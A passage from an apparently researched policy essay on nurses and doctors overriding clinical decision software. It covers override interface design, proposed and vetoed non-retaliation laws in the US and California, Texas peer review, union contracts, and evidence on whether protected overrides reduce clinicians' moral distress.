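These "users" are short sets of rules with some random noise. For each case, the program picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the estimated risk and on whether the simulated psychologist leans towards raising estimates, lowering them or deferring. The program represents friction as a threshold. If it picks an override whose probability was below the threshold, it changes the override to an acceptance. For example, a simulated psychologist might have a 70% chance of accepting an estimate, a 20% chance of raising it and a 10% chance of lowering it. A threshold of 15% would turn every attempt to lower the estimate into an acceptance, raising the acceptance rate from 70% to 80%.

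So the designers set the direction of the effect in advance, and the 22.9 points mostly reflect the numbers they chose. The simulation also can't show that the confirmation takes clinicians little time. Cenacchi and colleagues report that 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, but they were timing a computer clicking a button.

The simulation study acknowledges that simulated clinicians can't reproduce expert reasoning, and it recommends a pilot with real ones before anybody relies on the results. It still describes the confirmation step as a "calibrated guardrail" that improves safety. The step would improve safety only if most of the overrides it discouraged were mistakes. The simulation is a reasonable way to test whether the buttons and logs work, but we can learn very little from it about how a tired nurse would respond to an extra click. The warfarin trial is much better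 evidence that friction can change what clinicians do, and it also shows that friction prevents some overrides that patients need.

### The woman with indigestion under three designs

Triage nurses have three to five minutes to assess each patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a qualitative study. The table shows how much of that time the nurse might spend changing the woman's triage level from 4 to 2. The times are rough guesses for a moderately busy department, since no study has timed these three designs side by side.

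| Design | Time until level 2 takes effect | People needed before it does | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft stop: the nurse picks level 2 and then a reason code | 15 seconds | 1 | None |
| Second-person approval: she stays at level 4 until the charge nurse agrees | 6 minutes | 2 | None |
| Immediate change with later review | 5 seconds | 1 | 30 seconds for the nurse to write a note, and 3 minutes for a reviewer |

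The soft stop and the immediate change both fit easily into the nurse's few minutes, but approval doesn't, because the nurse has to find the charge nurse, explain the case and wait. Meanwhile, the woman sits in the waiting room and the next patient stands at the desk. Six minutes is also optimistic, since approval could take half an hour if the charge nurse is helping with a cardiac arrest.

Requiring approval makes more sense when an override lowers a patient's priority. Say the software had rated the woman level 2 because of a fast pulse, and the nurse thought she was just anxious and wanted to lower her to level 4. She would keep her place near the front of the queue while the nurse waited for the charge nurse's approval. Another patient might wait six more minutes for a bed, but a possible heart attack wouldn't go unattended.

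### What a penalty-free override needs

The override control should be on the same screen as the recommendation, and using it should take about as much effort as accepting. This is cheap to build, but with less friction, more clinicians will reject good advice by habit or by accident. A department might reasonably keep a stronger stop for the few errors that are nearly always dangerous.

A decision to raise a patient's urgency should take effect immediately, on one person's authority. This will cause some over-triage, meaning that some beds and ambulances go to patients who could have waited. If the hospital requires a check on decisions to lower urgency, it needs someone free to make that check on every shift. When nobody responds in time, the patient should keep the higher priority, as under the English ambulance rules. The service will then send some ambulances that a clinician would have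 cancelled.

Staff should be able to give a short reason after an override has taken effect, from a list that includes a software fault. The hospital will lose some detail because people forget or choose the quickest option. Someone also has to keep the list up to date and read the free-text notes that don't fit it.

After an override, the program should confirm that the new triage level has reached every screen that displays it, and notify the people who need to act. Connecting programs from different vendors can be expensive, and each message interrupts a charge nurse who is already interrupted too often. Managers don't need a message about every override, and a nurse may hesitate to override if she knows they will get one.

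Reviewers should examine both overrides and a sample of accepted recommendations, and judge each decision by what the clinician knew at the time. These reviews are probably the largest running cost. In a department with 150 patients a day, where nurses override one recommendation in ten, reviewing all 15 overrides and 15 acceptances at three minutes each would take an hour and a half every day. Reviewing a third of them would take half an hour. The hospital would also have to keep the reviews out of performance ratings, and so give up a convenient way to find nurses who override carelessly.

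## Laws, contracts and peer review that forbid retaliation

A hospital can promise not to penalize nurses for overrides, but a new manager can break that promise. A non-retaliation rule gives the nurse somewhere else to complain. California's legislature passed a bill specifically protecting overrides in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. U.S. senators had introduced a similar federal bill in October 2025. Without such a law, nurses have to rely on broader protections, such as whistleblower laws, union contracts and, in Texas, peer review.

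### What a rule has to settle

Suppose the nurse raises the woman with indigestion from level 4 to level 2, and a month later a manager moves the nurse to permanent night shifts. A rule against retaliation helps only if it covers this nurse, the override and the change of shift.

A rule can easily cover an employed nurse, but it may not cover an agency nurse, an unlicensed call handler or a doctor who only has admitting privileges. The protected act here is changing the triage level. At a hospital that requires a supervisor's approval, the nurse could only have requested that change, so a rule that protects only overrides would exclude the nurses with the least freedom. The rule also has to treat the nurse's move to night shifts as an adverse employment action, which a ban on unfair dismissal would not do.

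A rule against retaliation needs a way to establish why a manager acted against a nurse. It must specify how closely the override and the manager's action have to be connected, and who has to prove the connection. It must also specify who decides, which could be a labor agency, a court, an arbitrator or a panel of nurses. The remedy has to make complaining worthwhile. Back pay alone would do little for a nurse moved to a worse schedule at the same wage.

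### The Right to Override Act

Senator Markey introduced the federal bill, S. 2997, with Senator Richard Blumenthal on October 9, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. Senate bill protects employed nurses, contractors, home health aides, doctors with admitting privileges, and people who decide coverage for a health plan. A nurse at naviHealth who approved a longer stay than the algorithm forecast could therefore complain if managers gave the nurse a poor review for it.

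The bill would require employers to let these professionals override software "in a timely manner" when they judge at the time that an override is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, even if the override turns out to be wrong. This right would remove Beebe's reason for drawing blood she thought unnecessary. The bill doesn't define "timely". A six-minute wait for the charge nurse's approval might be timely for a discharge plan but hardly for a possible heart attack.

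On its face, the bill also doesn't require the override to be reasonable, although the professional has to act within their scope of practice. Patients could still sue for malpractice, but a hospital that gave a nurse a poor review for a careless override would be taking a legal risk.

Adverse employment actions include dismissal, suspension, demotion, any disciplinary action, a "retaliatory investigation", a more burdensome schedule, a missed promotion or raise, unsuitable duties, loss of admitting privileges and an adverse performance review. Any other action or inaction that leaves the professional materially worse off also counts. The list therefore covers the milder penalties, such as the move to nights, that nurses would find hardest to challenge under ordinary employment law.

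Other parts of the bill are meant to prevent disputes. Employers would have to train staff in how and when to override, and adopt a written policy on overrides that also limits the sharing of an individual's override data. They would have to set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members of any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least quarterly to review how the employer applies its policies and to suggest improvements. The employer would have to consider these suggestions but could reject them, and the committee could not rule on an individual nurse's case.

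Two federal departments would enforce the bill. The civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services would handle complaints about the policies, training and committee, and the Department of Labor would handle retaliation. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for a repeat violation. Any union representative could file a complaint for the nurse, even if the nurse didn't belong to that union.

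The nurse could also sue in federal court, whether or not the department acted. The court could award actual damages or up to three times that amount, plus attorney's fees, and could order temporary reinstatement while the case was pending. An employer couldn't use an agreement signed before the dispute to force the nurse into private arbitration.

For a nurse moved to nights on the same pay, actual damages might be small, so the amounts set in the bill matter more. A court could award $5,000 to $20,000 for an adverse employment action over an override, but $10,000 to $100,000 for retaliation against someone who complained about a violation or exercised "any right provided under this Act". Overriding is presumably one of those rights, so the same move to nights might fall under both ranges, and a court would have to choose between them.

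### When the hospital has another reason

Few managers write down that they are punishing a nurse for an override. They usually give another reason, and sometimes it is partly true. Suppose the hospital requires a note explaining every override by the end of the shift, and the nurse didn't write the one about the woman with indigestion until the next day. The manager says the late note was the reason for the move to nights.

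The answer depends on the causation standard, which sets how large a part the override must have played in the decision. Under the strictest standard, the employer breaks the rule only if it acted "solely" because of the override. Many employment statutes use the word "because", which courts usually read as requiring a but-for cause. The nurse then has to show that the move wouldn't have happened without the override, but not that the override was the only reason.

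For complaints to the Labor Department, the Senate bill borrows a third standard from AIR21, the 2000 law that protects airline workers who report safety violations. The worker must show that the protected act was a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the employer's decision. The employer can then avoid liability only by proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The worker doesn't have to prove that the manager meant to retaliate, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case about a financial whistleblower law with the same burdens of proof.

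The table applies the three standards to the late note.

| What really happened | "Solely" | But-for cause | Contributing factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager didn't care about the late note and used it as an excuse | Nurse wins | Nurse wins | Nurse wins |
| The override and the note both mattered, and neither would have been enough alone | Hospital wins | Nurse wins | Nurse wins |
| Both mattered, but the note would have been enough alone | Hospital wins | Hospital wins | Hospital wins if it can prove this by clear and convincing evidence |

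The word "solely" harms nurses most in the second row. A busy nurse breaks some documentation rule in most weeks, and a manager annoyed about an override will probably notice the next lapse. If that lapse plays any genuine part in the decision, the nurse loses the claim.

In the third row, the but-for and contributing-factor standards differ mainly in who has to prove what. Suppose the person deciding the case has heard all the evidence and thinks it 60% likely that the hospital would have moved the nurse for the late note alone. A nurse who has to prove that the override was a but-for cause would lose. Under the aviation standard, the hospital would lose, because it needs clear and convincing evidence and 60% falls well short of that. It would need stronger evidence, such as records showing that it moved other nurses to nights for late notes. It would struggle to meet the standard if 40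 other nurses filed late notes that year and all kept their day shifts.

The Senate bill applies the aviation standard only to complaints handled by the Labor Department, and its section on private lawsuits sets no burden of proof. A court would have only the word "because" in the ban to go on, and might well require proof of a but-for cause. A nurse could then win at the department and lose in court on the same evidence. This looks like a drafting oversight that one extra sentence would fix.

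### How California narrowed AB 2575

In 2022 Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 858, that would have let hospital workers override health information technology and clinical guidelines if the patient's doctor approved. The bill would also have barred retaliation against workers who asked to override them or who discussed these issues with colleagues.

Assemblymember Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. The version the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment considered on April 8 was far broader than the text that reached the governor. The table's March column comes from that committee's analysis, the April column from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the September column from the enrolled text, the final wording that both houses passed.

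| | March 18 | April 23 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Any scientific hardware or software used for a medical or nursing objective at a health facility | Automated decision systems and generative AI that inform patient care | AI systems that aid decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment |
| Protected act | Overriding, asking to override, or complying | Overriding or relying on the output | Overriding or relying on the output |
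| Causal link | "Based on" | "Based solely on" | "Based solely on" |
| Duties the worker still has | To act within their scope of practice | To meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and exercise independent judgment | The same, and to follow the employer's written policies, except any that require deference to the software |

(The March wording had a flaw of its own. It barred retaliation based on "both" an override and compliance, which, read literally, would have protected hardly anyone.)

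The April changes were a response to objections in the privacy committee. TechNet and two other groups wrote that the bill could cover note-taking and scheduling software. They also objected to a separate ban on technology that would "replace or limit" a worker's judgment, pointing out that programs that find tumours on scans have done part of radiologists' work for more than a decade. Ortega agreed to remove that ban, narrow the definition of the software and add the word "solely".

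The amendment dropped requests to override, which removed protection from nurses who must ask before they can change anything. AB 858 had protected those requests. A points score such as the National Early Warning Score probably fell outside the final definition, because it adds up fixed points and doesn't infer anything. The labor committee had pointed out that the bill didn't define "employer", and the enrolled text still doesn't.

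AB 2575 was better than the Senate bill in one way, because it protected workers who relied on the software as well as those who overrode it. A nurse who followed the program's recommendation to leave the woman at level 4 could not be punished solely for doing so if the nurse had met the standard of care. The federal ban on adverse employment actions covers only the override, so it addresses half of Ortega's "double bind".

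In Capitol Weekly, David Simon of the California Hospital Association objected that clinicians would be "insulated from remedial actions" if a patient came to harm after an override. Ortega planned an amendment clarifying that employers could discipline workers for reasons other than the override.

Ortega's argument is stronger on the enrolled text. A hospital could discipline a nurse whose override fell below the standard of care, and it could use that failure as evidence that it had not retaliated. After the veto, the association's bill tracker, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, described the bill as banning adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". That is true only in a limited sense. If a patient were harmed after a reasonable decision, the hospital would find it hard to defend punishing the nurse for the outcome under the bill. The association's objection is stronger against the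 federal bill, which protects the clinician's judgment without requiring it to meet any standard.

Cost was another complaint. In May, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that enforcing the retaliation ban would cost the Labor Commissioner more than $300,000 a year. By the end of July, the commissioner's office was estimating $3 million to $7 million, according to Capitol Weekly. The wording of the ban had barely changed in between, so the two estimates were presumably based on very different guesses about the workload.

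The largest cost estimate came from the University of California, which expected to spend about $30 million a year, mainly on collecting technical details from vendors about every clinical decision system it used. Those costs had little to do with retaliation. They came from a part of the bill that would have required employers to tell staff how each system worked. The June version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), reduced this requirement to an inventory and a set of summaries that staff could request. The enrolled text has no disclosure section, so the university's estimate is a poor guide to what the final bill would have cost.

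The bill nearly failed in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records 18 votes in favour and 10 against on August 28, with 12 senators not voting. The bill needed 21 votes to pass. The Senate agreed unanimously to reconsider it, then passed it on August 31 after a further amendment. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the same day by 51 votes to 16.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, objecting that clinical standards are outside the Labor Commissioner's expertise. Nonalgorithmic points out that his veto message does not discuss the bill's other main provision, on whether developers and hospitals could escape liability by citing a clinician's failure to override.

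The legislature had tried to address this objection in advance. Under the enrolled text, the commissioner would decide only whether the employer had retaliated. The commissioner could consider evidence of other reasons for the employer's action, such as an alleged failure to meet the standard of care. But the bill expressly did not require the commissioner to decide whether the worker had met that standard, and the ruling would not have settled any malpractice case or licensing decision.

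This division of labour works well for the late note, because the commissioner needs no medical knowledge to look at how the hospital treated other nurses whose notes were late.

It works less well when the hospital says the override was bad care. Suppose the manager argues that the woman plainly had indigestion and no competent nurse would have given her a bed ahead of sicker patients. The commissioner could try to avoid the clinical question by asking only whether the manager sincerely believed this. But one of the best ways to test sincerity is to ask whether the criticism makes sense, and a grey, sweating woman of 58 is a good reason to suspect a heart attack. Considering that evidence would mean judging clinical standards to some degree, as Newsom feared, while ignoring it would let a hospital defeat many complaints just by alleging a clinical error.

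The word "solely" doesn't resolve this, because the override and the alleged error are the same act. A hospital could say it punished the nurse for poor judgment rather than for the override, and the nurse could reply that the judgment being punished was the decision to override.

The governor had identified a real difficulty, but it was not obviously a reason to reject the bill. In malpractice trials, juries without medical training hear expert witnesses and then decide whether doctors and nurses met the standard of care. The Labor Commissioner could hear experts too, though that would make each case slower and more expensive, which may partly explain the higher cost estimate.

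The unions took the veto of AB 2575 fairly calmly. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that labor leaders had pressed him to sign. AB 2575 and the other bill he rejected would both have protected health care workers. The president of the California Nurses Association nevertheless called the signing of the others "a historic day in California".

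### What California enacted instead

AB 1979, written by Assemblymember Mia Bonta and signed by Newsom, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. It also bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for a licensed professional. According to Nonalgorithmic, the law brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality rules as well.

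An earlier version of the California Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), as amended in April, would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The later requirement to take "reasonable steps" is less strict. A facility might meet it with a written policy and a working override button, even if its nurses were afraid to press the button.

AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed, would have let workers file a complaint. AB 1979 doesn't replace that specific protection, but it does require the facility to preserve independent judgment. If the manager moves our nurse to night shifts, the nurse can argue that the hospital failed in that duty.

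AB 1979 may still help indirectly. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. A nurse who tells a supervisor that the hospital punishes overrides could now say that the practice violates AB 1979. The state applies the contributing-factor standard to such cases, and the employer must prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. This is much more favourable to the nurse than a "solely" standard would have been.

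Another California law, section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code, protects staff at health facilities who complain about the quality or safety of care. If an employer penalises a worker within 120 days of a complaint it knew about, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. A nurse who had reported the triage program as unsafe before the move to nights would benefit from this presumption.

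Both laws protect complaints but don't clearly protect the override itself, so a nurse who changes a triage score from 4 to 2 without reporting the problem may not be protected. Nurses therefore have a practical reason to report a faulty recommendation as well as override it, though few will have time to do so on every shift.

### Safe harbor in Texas

Under Texas's safe harbor law, a nurse who believes an employer's request would violate the nurse's duty to a patient can ask a nursing peer review committee for a ruling. All but small employers must have such a committee. At least three-quarters of its members must be nurses, and people with authority over the requesting nurse's employment cannot sit on it for a safe harbor case.

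The nurse has to make the request in writing before doing what the employer asked, although a short form is enough at first. The employer may not punish the nurse for making the request in good faith, and the nurse can sue if it does. While the committee considers the request, the nurse may carry out the order without risking discipline by the state Board of Nursing. The committee normally has 14 days to decide. Safe harbor doesn't protect the nurse from a malpractice suit.

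Suppose the charge nurse tells our nurse to leave the woman with indigestion at level 4. In Texas, the nurse could fill in the form, leave the 4 in place and have the committee examine the order afterwards. This protects the nurse's licence but doesn't help the woman, who is still in the waiting room. The form is most useful to a nurse who follows a decision under protest, rather than one who overrides it.

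A separate Texas provision protects nurses who refuse to do something that would violate the nursing law or the board's rules. If a nurse asks for peer review and refuses to act in the meantime, the employer must consider the committee's ruling before disciplining the nurse. The committee has the right expertise to judge the case, but its ruling isn't binding if a nurse administrator believes in good faith that it is wrong.

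Safe harbor also requires a request from the employer. If a nurse changes the program's score from 4 to 2 and nobody has given an order, there may be nothing for the committee to review. A standing instruction to follow the program's score might count as a request, but a nurse would be taking a risk by relying on that. The Nevada dispute fits the law better because a charge nurse told Adam Hart to start fluids after a sepsis flag. In Texas, a nurse in that position could have asked for a ruling on the order.

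### Union contracts

A union can negotiate much of the same protection. American union contracts commonly allow an employer to discipline workers only for just cause. If a hospital suspended the nurse for the override, the union could file a grievance and take it to an arbitrator if the two sides couldn't settle it. The hospital would normally have to show that the nurse knew the rule, that the rule was reasonable, and that the hospital had treated other nurses the same way.

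Milder penalties are harder to challenge. Moving a nurse to nights may not count as discipline, and many contracts leave scheduling largely to management. A union that wants to protect overrides therefore has good reason to ask for a clause that names them and covers schedules and performance reviews. It could also ask for clinicians to decide whether a disputed override was reasonable, since arbitrators are usually experts in labor relations and, like the Labor Commissioner, lack clinical expertise.

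A union contract can tailor the rule to the software a hospital uses, and the parties can change the rule within a few years if it works badly. But most American nurses don't have a union contract, and those who most need protection may work at hospitals where the union is weak or absent. The Senate bill would leave stronger contract terms in place, so unions could treat the bill as a minimum.

### Who should judge the override

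Newsom's objection was about who decides, and there are several ways to meet it.

Under the federal bill, the Labor Department would have to ask whether the nurse judged the override appropriate and acted within the scope of practice, but not whether a competent nurse would have agreed. This test would be simpler for a labor agency to apply because it mostly avoids clinical judgment. It would also make it harder for hospitals to correct nurses who override carelessly, which might harm patients.

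Under aviation law, the Labor Department decides whether an airline retaliated against a worker who reported a safety problem, while the Federal Aviation Administration investigates the problem separately. The worker is protected if they reasonably believed there was a problem, even if they were wrong. California could similarly protect an override that a nurse reasonably believed was in the patient's interest. The commissioner would still have to decide whether the belief was reasonable, so the office would need qualified advice on clinical matters.

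Texas has a panel of nurses decide the clinical question, which answers the governor's objection most directly. The process would need three changes to work for overrides. The nurse should be able to override first and ask for review later. The hospital shouldn't be able to set aside the panel's ruling. The panel should include nurses from other hospitals, because colleagues may be reluctant to contradict a manager they see every day, or may side with a friend.

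A workable rule could combine peer review with enforcement by the labor agency. When a hospital claims that an override was bad care, a panel of independent nurses or doctors would decide whether a competent clinician could have made the same decision with the information available at the time. The agency would accept that finding and then use the contributing-factor standard to decide why the employer acted. Complaints about late notes and other paperwork would go straight to the agency. The panels would cost money. A nurse who had been moved to nights might also wait weeks for a ruling, so the agency would need the power to restore the old schedule in the meantime. AB 2575 would have given the Labor Commissioner that power.

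No state has tried this combination for overrides, so its effects are uncertain. It would at least let hospitals discipline nurses for bad decisions, which was the hospitals' main concern, while making it harder for them to use a late note as an excuse to retaliate.

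## Whether protected overrides reduce moral distress and injury

Independent panels and labor investigators cost money. One argument for funding them is that protected overrides would spare clinicians the moral distress of having to act against their own judgment. An override lets a nurse move the woman with indigestion from level 4 to level 2, and a non-retaliation rule removes the fear of doing so. Distress would therefore fall, and fewer nurses would go on to suffer a moral injury.

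Researchers have tested only parts of the argument, mostly with surveys, although each step sounds reasonable. There is also evidence that making a painful decision can hurt more than having someone else make it.

### Three theories behind the argument

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the idea of moral distress in *Nursing Practice: The Ethical Issues* (1984). He distinguished it from moral uncertainty, in which a nurse doesn't know what is right, and from a moral dilemma, in which two moral principles conflict. In moral distress, the nurse knows what is right, but the institution stands in the way. A protected right to override should remove this kind of distress if it removes the institutional obstacle. Many disagreements with software, however, are closer to moral uncertainty. A nurse who is 60% sure that the program is wrong doesn't know the right action, and permission to override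 doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

In a 2009 paper on war veterans, the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues set out an influential account of moral injury. In their model, people who blame a terrible act on circumstances are more likely to recover than people who blame it on a permanent flaw in their own character. An override right could prevent some injuries by letting nurses avoid the act. But nurses with that right could no longer tell themselves they had no choice, an explanation that can help people recover.

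Robert Karasek's theory of job control comes from research on ordinary work. In a 1979 study of American and Swedish workers, he found the most mental strain in jobs that combined heavy demands with little say over how to do the work. An override right gives triage nurses more say, but it doesn't reduce the number of patients, and it adds work if every override needs a note. The right to override one program may also be too small a change to the job to affect strain.

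All three theories give some reason to expect that an override right would help a nurse who is sure what to do but is prevented from doing it. They give much less reason to expect this for a nurse who is unsure, or who overrides the program and turns out to be wrong.

### How researchers measure distress and injury

A common questionnaire, the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, lists 27 situations. Respondents rate, from 0 to 4, how often each one happens and how distressing it is. Multiplying the two ratings for each situation and adding the products gives a total from 0 to 432.

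One of the 27 situations is fearing retribution for speaking up. Others include taking part, for fear of a lawsuit, in care the respondent disagrees with, having more patients than is safe, and lacking beds or equipment. If a non-retaliation rule completely removed the fear of retribution, the score for that item could fall by at most 16 points. The rule might also lower the scores for a few related items, but most would stay the same. One related item is feeling pressured to carry out unnecessary tests, which is how Melissa Beebe described drawing her patient's blood.

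Shorter measures are easier to repeat, since a nurse can answer a single question at the end of a shift. Palmer and colleagues asked clinicians one question about their overall moral distress, with five answers from "none" to "severe". The Moral Distress Thermometer is a scale from 0 to 10. Miller (2023), in *307 Reducing Moral Distress in Burn/trauma Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, gave 24 nurses both the thermometer and the long questionnaire before they met clinical ethicists to discuss difficult cases. A single rating doesn't show whether the distress came from a manager, a program or a shortage of beds.

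Questionnaires on moral injury measure lasting symptoms. Respondents to the Moral Injury Symptom Scale for health professionals rate ten statements from 1 to 10, on matters such as guilt, shame, betrayal and loss of trust. *Identifying Sources of Moral Distress Amongst Critical Care Staff* cites a three-month study of health workers early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in which moral distress declined while moral injury remained stable. So a hospital whose distress scores fell after it introduced an override policy couldn't assume that the policy had prevented any moral injuries.

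### Acting against one's values

There is reasonable evidence that clinicians feel worse when they act against their own judgment. In the spring of 2020, when New York State's hospitals were full, Chou, Abramson and colleagues asked 164 doctors there to rate their distress during their first COVID-19 triage decision on a scale from 1 to 10 (*Factors Related to Self-Reported Distress Experienced by Physicians*, 2021). The 28 who said the decision was inconsistent with their core values gave an average rating of 8.4, compared with 5.6 for the other 136. Severe distress (9 or 10) affected 57% of the first group and 13% of the second.

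After adjusting for age, experience and other differences, Chou and colleagues estimated that acting against core values multiplied the odds of severe distress by about six. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 20, and only about 10% of the clinicians who received the survey answered it. Doctors who felt terrible afterwards may also have been more likely to describe the decision as a betrayal of their values. Shortages of beds or ventilators probably often kept doctors from acting on their values, and a right to override would not have fixed those shortages.

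*Experience of moral distress among doctors at emergency departments in Stockholm* describes a situation closer to a conflict with triage software. The doctors felt moral distress when they had little flexibility in their work and had to follow stricter triage criteria. Here too, the strict criteria came with a lack of beds and staff, so we can't tell from the interviews how much the criteria alone contributed.

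If constraint causes distress, clinicians should feel less of it where colleagues take their objections seriously. *Palliative care practice and moral distress during COVID-19 pandemic (PEOpLE-C19 study)* gives some support for this from Czech intensive care units. About half the respondents reported moral distress, but the odds were about half as high when others respected their opinion about inappropriate care. The confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 1.001, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or none. Respect for an opinion also gives a clinician less power than an override, because the team may listen and still continue the treatment.

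Bolton, Willis and Byrne (2025) reviewed 20 studies in *The Role of Leadership in Supporting and Mitigating Moral Distress in Nursing* and concluded that nurses need managers who make them comfortable speaking up and respond well when they do. They didn't estimate how much distress such managers prevent. They also found that managers are often caught between the staff they speak for and the executives they answer to. A written rule might help a sympathetic manager resist pressure from executives to discipline a nurse.

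### Non-punitive hospitals

Research on medical errors addresses punishment more directly. In a hospital with a non-punitive culture, managers look for the causes of a mistake and don't automatically punish the person who made it. In 2016, Rebecca Quillivan and colleagues published a survey of nurses at a specialised children's hospital in the United States. Nurses who saw the hospital's response to errors as less punitive reported less psychological, physical and professional distress after being involved in a patient safety event.

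Hospital support statistically accounted for all of the link with physical and professional distress, and part of the link with psychological distress. This suggests that an employer who only refrains from punishment may do little good. If the woman with indigestion dies after a triage decision, the nurse may need somebody to talk to, time off, and help telling the family what happened, none of which a ban on retaliation provides.

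One weakness of the survey is that a nurse who is badly shaken after an error may come to see the hospital as harsh, even if it treats everyone alike. The survey also measured distress after an adverse event, whereas moral distress can arise on a shift when nobody is harmed.

### The Timișoara survey

The closest direct evidence on clinical software comes from *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing AI tools that scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for records.

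The nurses answered questions about moral distress, psychological safety and alert fatigue, the numbness that sets in after too many warnings. They also read eight scenarios and rated how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the software's recommendation. In one, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse considers dismissing the alert. Total scores could range from 8 to 40 and averaged 9.4 among the third of nurses with the least alert fatigue and 18.9 among the third with the most.

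Clej and colleagues then used mediation analysis to test whether moral distress helped explain this pattern. This method splits the link between two measurements into a part that runs through a third measurement and a part that doesn't. Nurses whose alert fatigue was one standard deviation higher had, on average, an intention to override that was 0.321 standard deviations higher. Of that, 0.108 (33.6%) ran through moral distress, and the other 0.213 was a direct link.

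The indirect effect through moral distress was weaker in nurses who felt safer with their teams. It was 0.142 for nurses one standard deviation below average in psychological safety and 0.041 for those one standard deviation above.

In this model, psychological safety changes how strongly distress is associated with the intention to override. The drop in that association from 0.142 to 0.041 means that distressed nurses in safer teams were less inclined to override than equally distressed nurses in less safe teams. The drop does not measure how distressed either group was.

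The same survey's correlation between psychological safety and moral distress, −0.31, is more relevant here. Nurses who felt safer tended to be less distressed, and differences in psychological safety could account for about a tenth of the variation in distress (−0.31 squared is about 0.1). This is consistent with fear contributing to distress, but also with distress making nurses feel less safe.

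The survey can't show that override rights lower distress. Clej and colleagues didn't compare nurses who had an override right with nurses who lacked one. Their outcome was the intention to override, and they considered distress only as a possible explanation for it. They also measured everything at the same time. More distressed nurses were more inclined to override (a correlation of 0.31), perhaps because distress turned them against the software. But nurses who often wanted to override may instead have met resistance and become distressed, or a badly staffed ward may have caused both.

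The questionnaires also overlapped. The moral distress scale included feeling pressured to follow a system's recommendation against their own judgment, and the alert fatigue scale included dismissing alerts without fully reading them. A nurse who dislikes the software would probably score high on both scales and on the intention to override it. Only 47 of the 239 nurses (19.7%) had received formal training on any of the tools, so some answers may reflect opinions about AI in general.

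Clej and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for later research. They also treat frequent overriding as a possible problem, since it can mean losing useful guidance. If they are right that distress leads to some overrides, protecting those overrides wouldn't address the cause of the distress.

### The burden of choosing

An override right gives the nurse a decision that the software would otherwise make. Some doctors found such decisions hard to bear during the pandemic. One doctor quoted in *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak* felt "like a judge who should play God".

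The best-known study of this burden, *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009), analysed 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and doctors had made it in the ten French cases. The American parents commonly spoke of guilt, and one mother said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents expressed guilt, even indirectly, and most seemed to be coping better.

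The two groups differed in other ways. The American parents' medical teams changed more often, French doctors gave parents less information about alternatives, and attitudes to medical authority may differ between the countries. So Botti and colleagues ran three experiments in which students at Cornell University imagined being the parents of a premature baby called Julie, who was on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. Continuing treatment carried a 40% chance of death or crippling neurological damage, and withdrawing it meant certain death. Some students made the decision, and others read that the doctors had made it.

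The students then rated emotions such as distress and guilt from 1 to 9. The table shows the average negative emotion.

| What the students read | Student chose | Doctors chose |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the doctors explained both options | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| Experiment 1: the doctors mentioned only withdrawal | Not tested | 7.53 |
| Experiment 2: when the doctors chose, they continued treatment | 6.97 | 6.25 |
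| Experiment 3: the doctors explained both options | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| Experiment 3: the doctors also said that withdrawal was the only thing left to do | 6.81 | 6.89 |

Students who made the decision generally felt worse, even though they were often more confident that it was the best one. The gap disappeared in the third experiment when the doctors said there was nothing else to be done. Botti and colleagues argue that choosers feel they caused the death, and that a firm medical recommendation weakens that feeling. Hiding a decision from the people it affects may not spare them, since students in the first experiment who weren't told about the alternative felt about as bad as those who had to choose.

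The second experiment comes closest to moral distress. Twenty students would have withdrawn treatment but read that the doctors had continued it, so somebody else had prevented what they thought was right. On Jameton's theory, they should have been especially upset. Botti and colleagues found no sign that disagreeing with the doctors made the students feel worse, although these 20 had little confidence in the decision. But we can't learn much about nurses who have to watch a patient deteriorate from 20 students who imagined a scene for 15 minutes.

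In the first experiment, the students who had to choose rated their liking for the role at 1.6 out of 9, yet they were less willing to hand the decision to the doctors than the other students were to take it from the doctors. Nurses may likewise want a right to override even if using it sometimes makes them feel worse, so their support for the right doesn't show that it would reduce their distress.

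Later research in France suggests that the main burden may be deciding alone. For *Living with a Crucial Decision* (2011), Caeymaex, Speranza and colleagues interviewed parents an average of nearly three years after their baby's death. Among those interviewed in person, 31 said they had shared the decision with the doctors, 18 said the doctors had made it, and six said they had made it themselves after receiving the medical facts. Parents valued shared decisions most. Most of those who had decided alone described the experience negatively, largely because they felt the staff had abandoned them. That group was very small, however, and many parents who had shared the decision still felt guilty.

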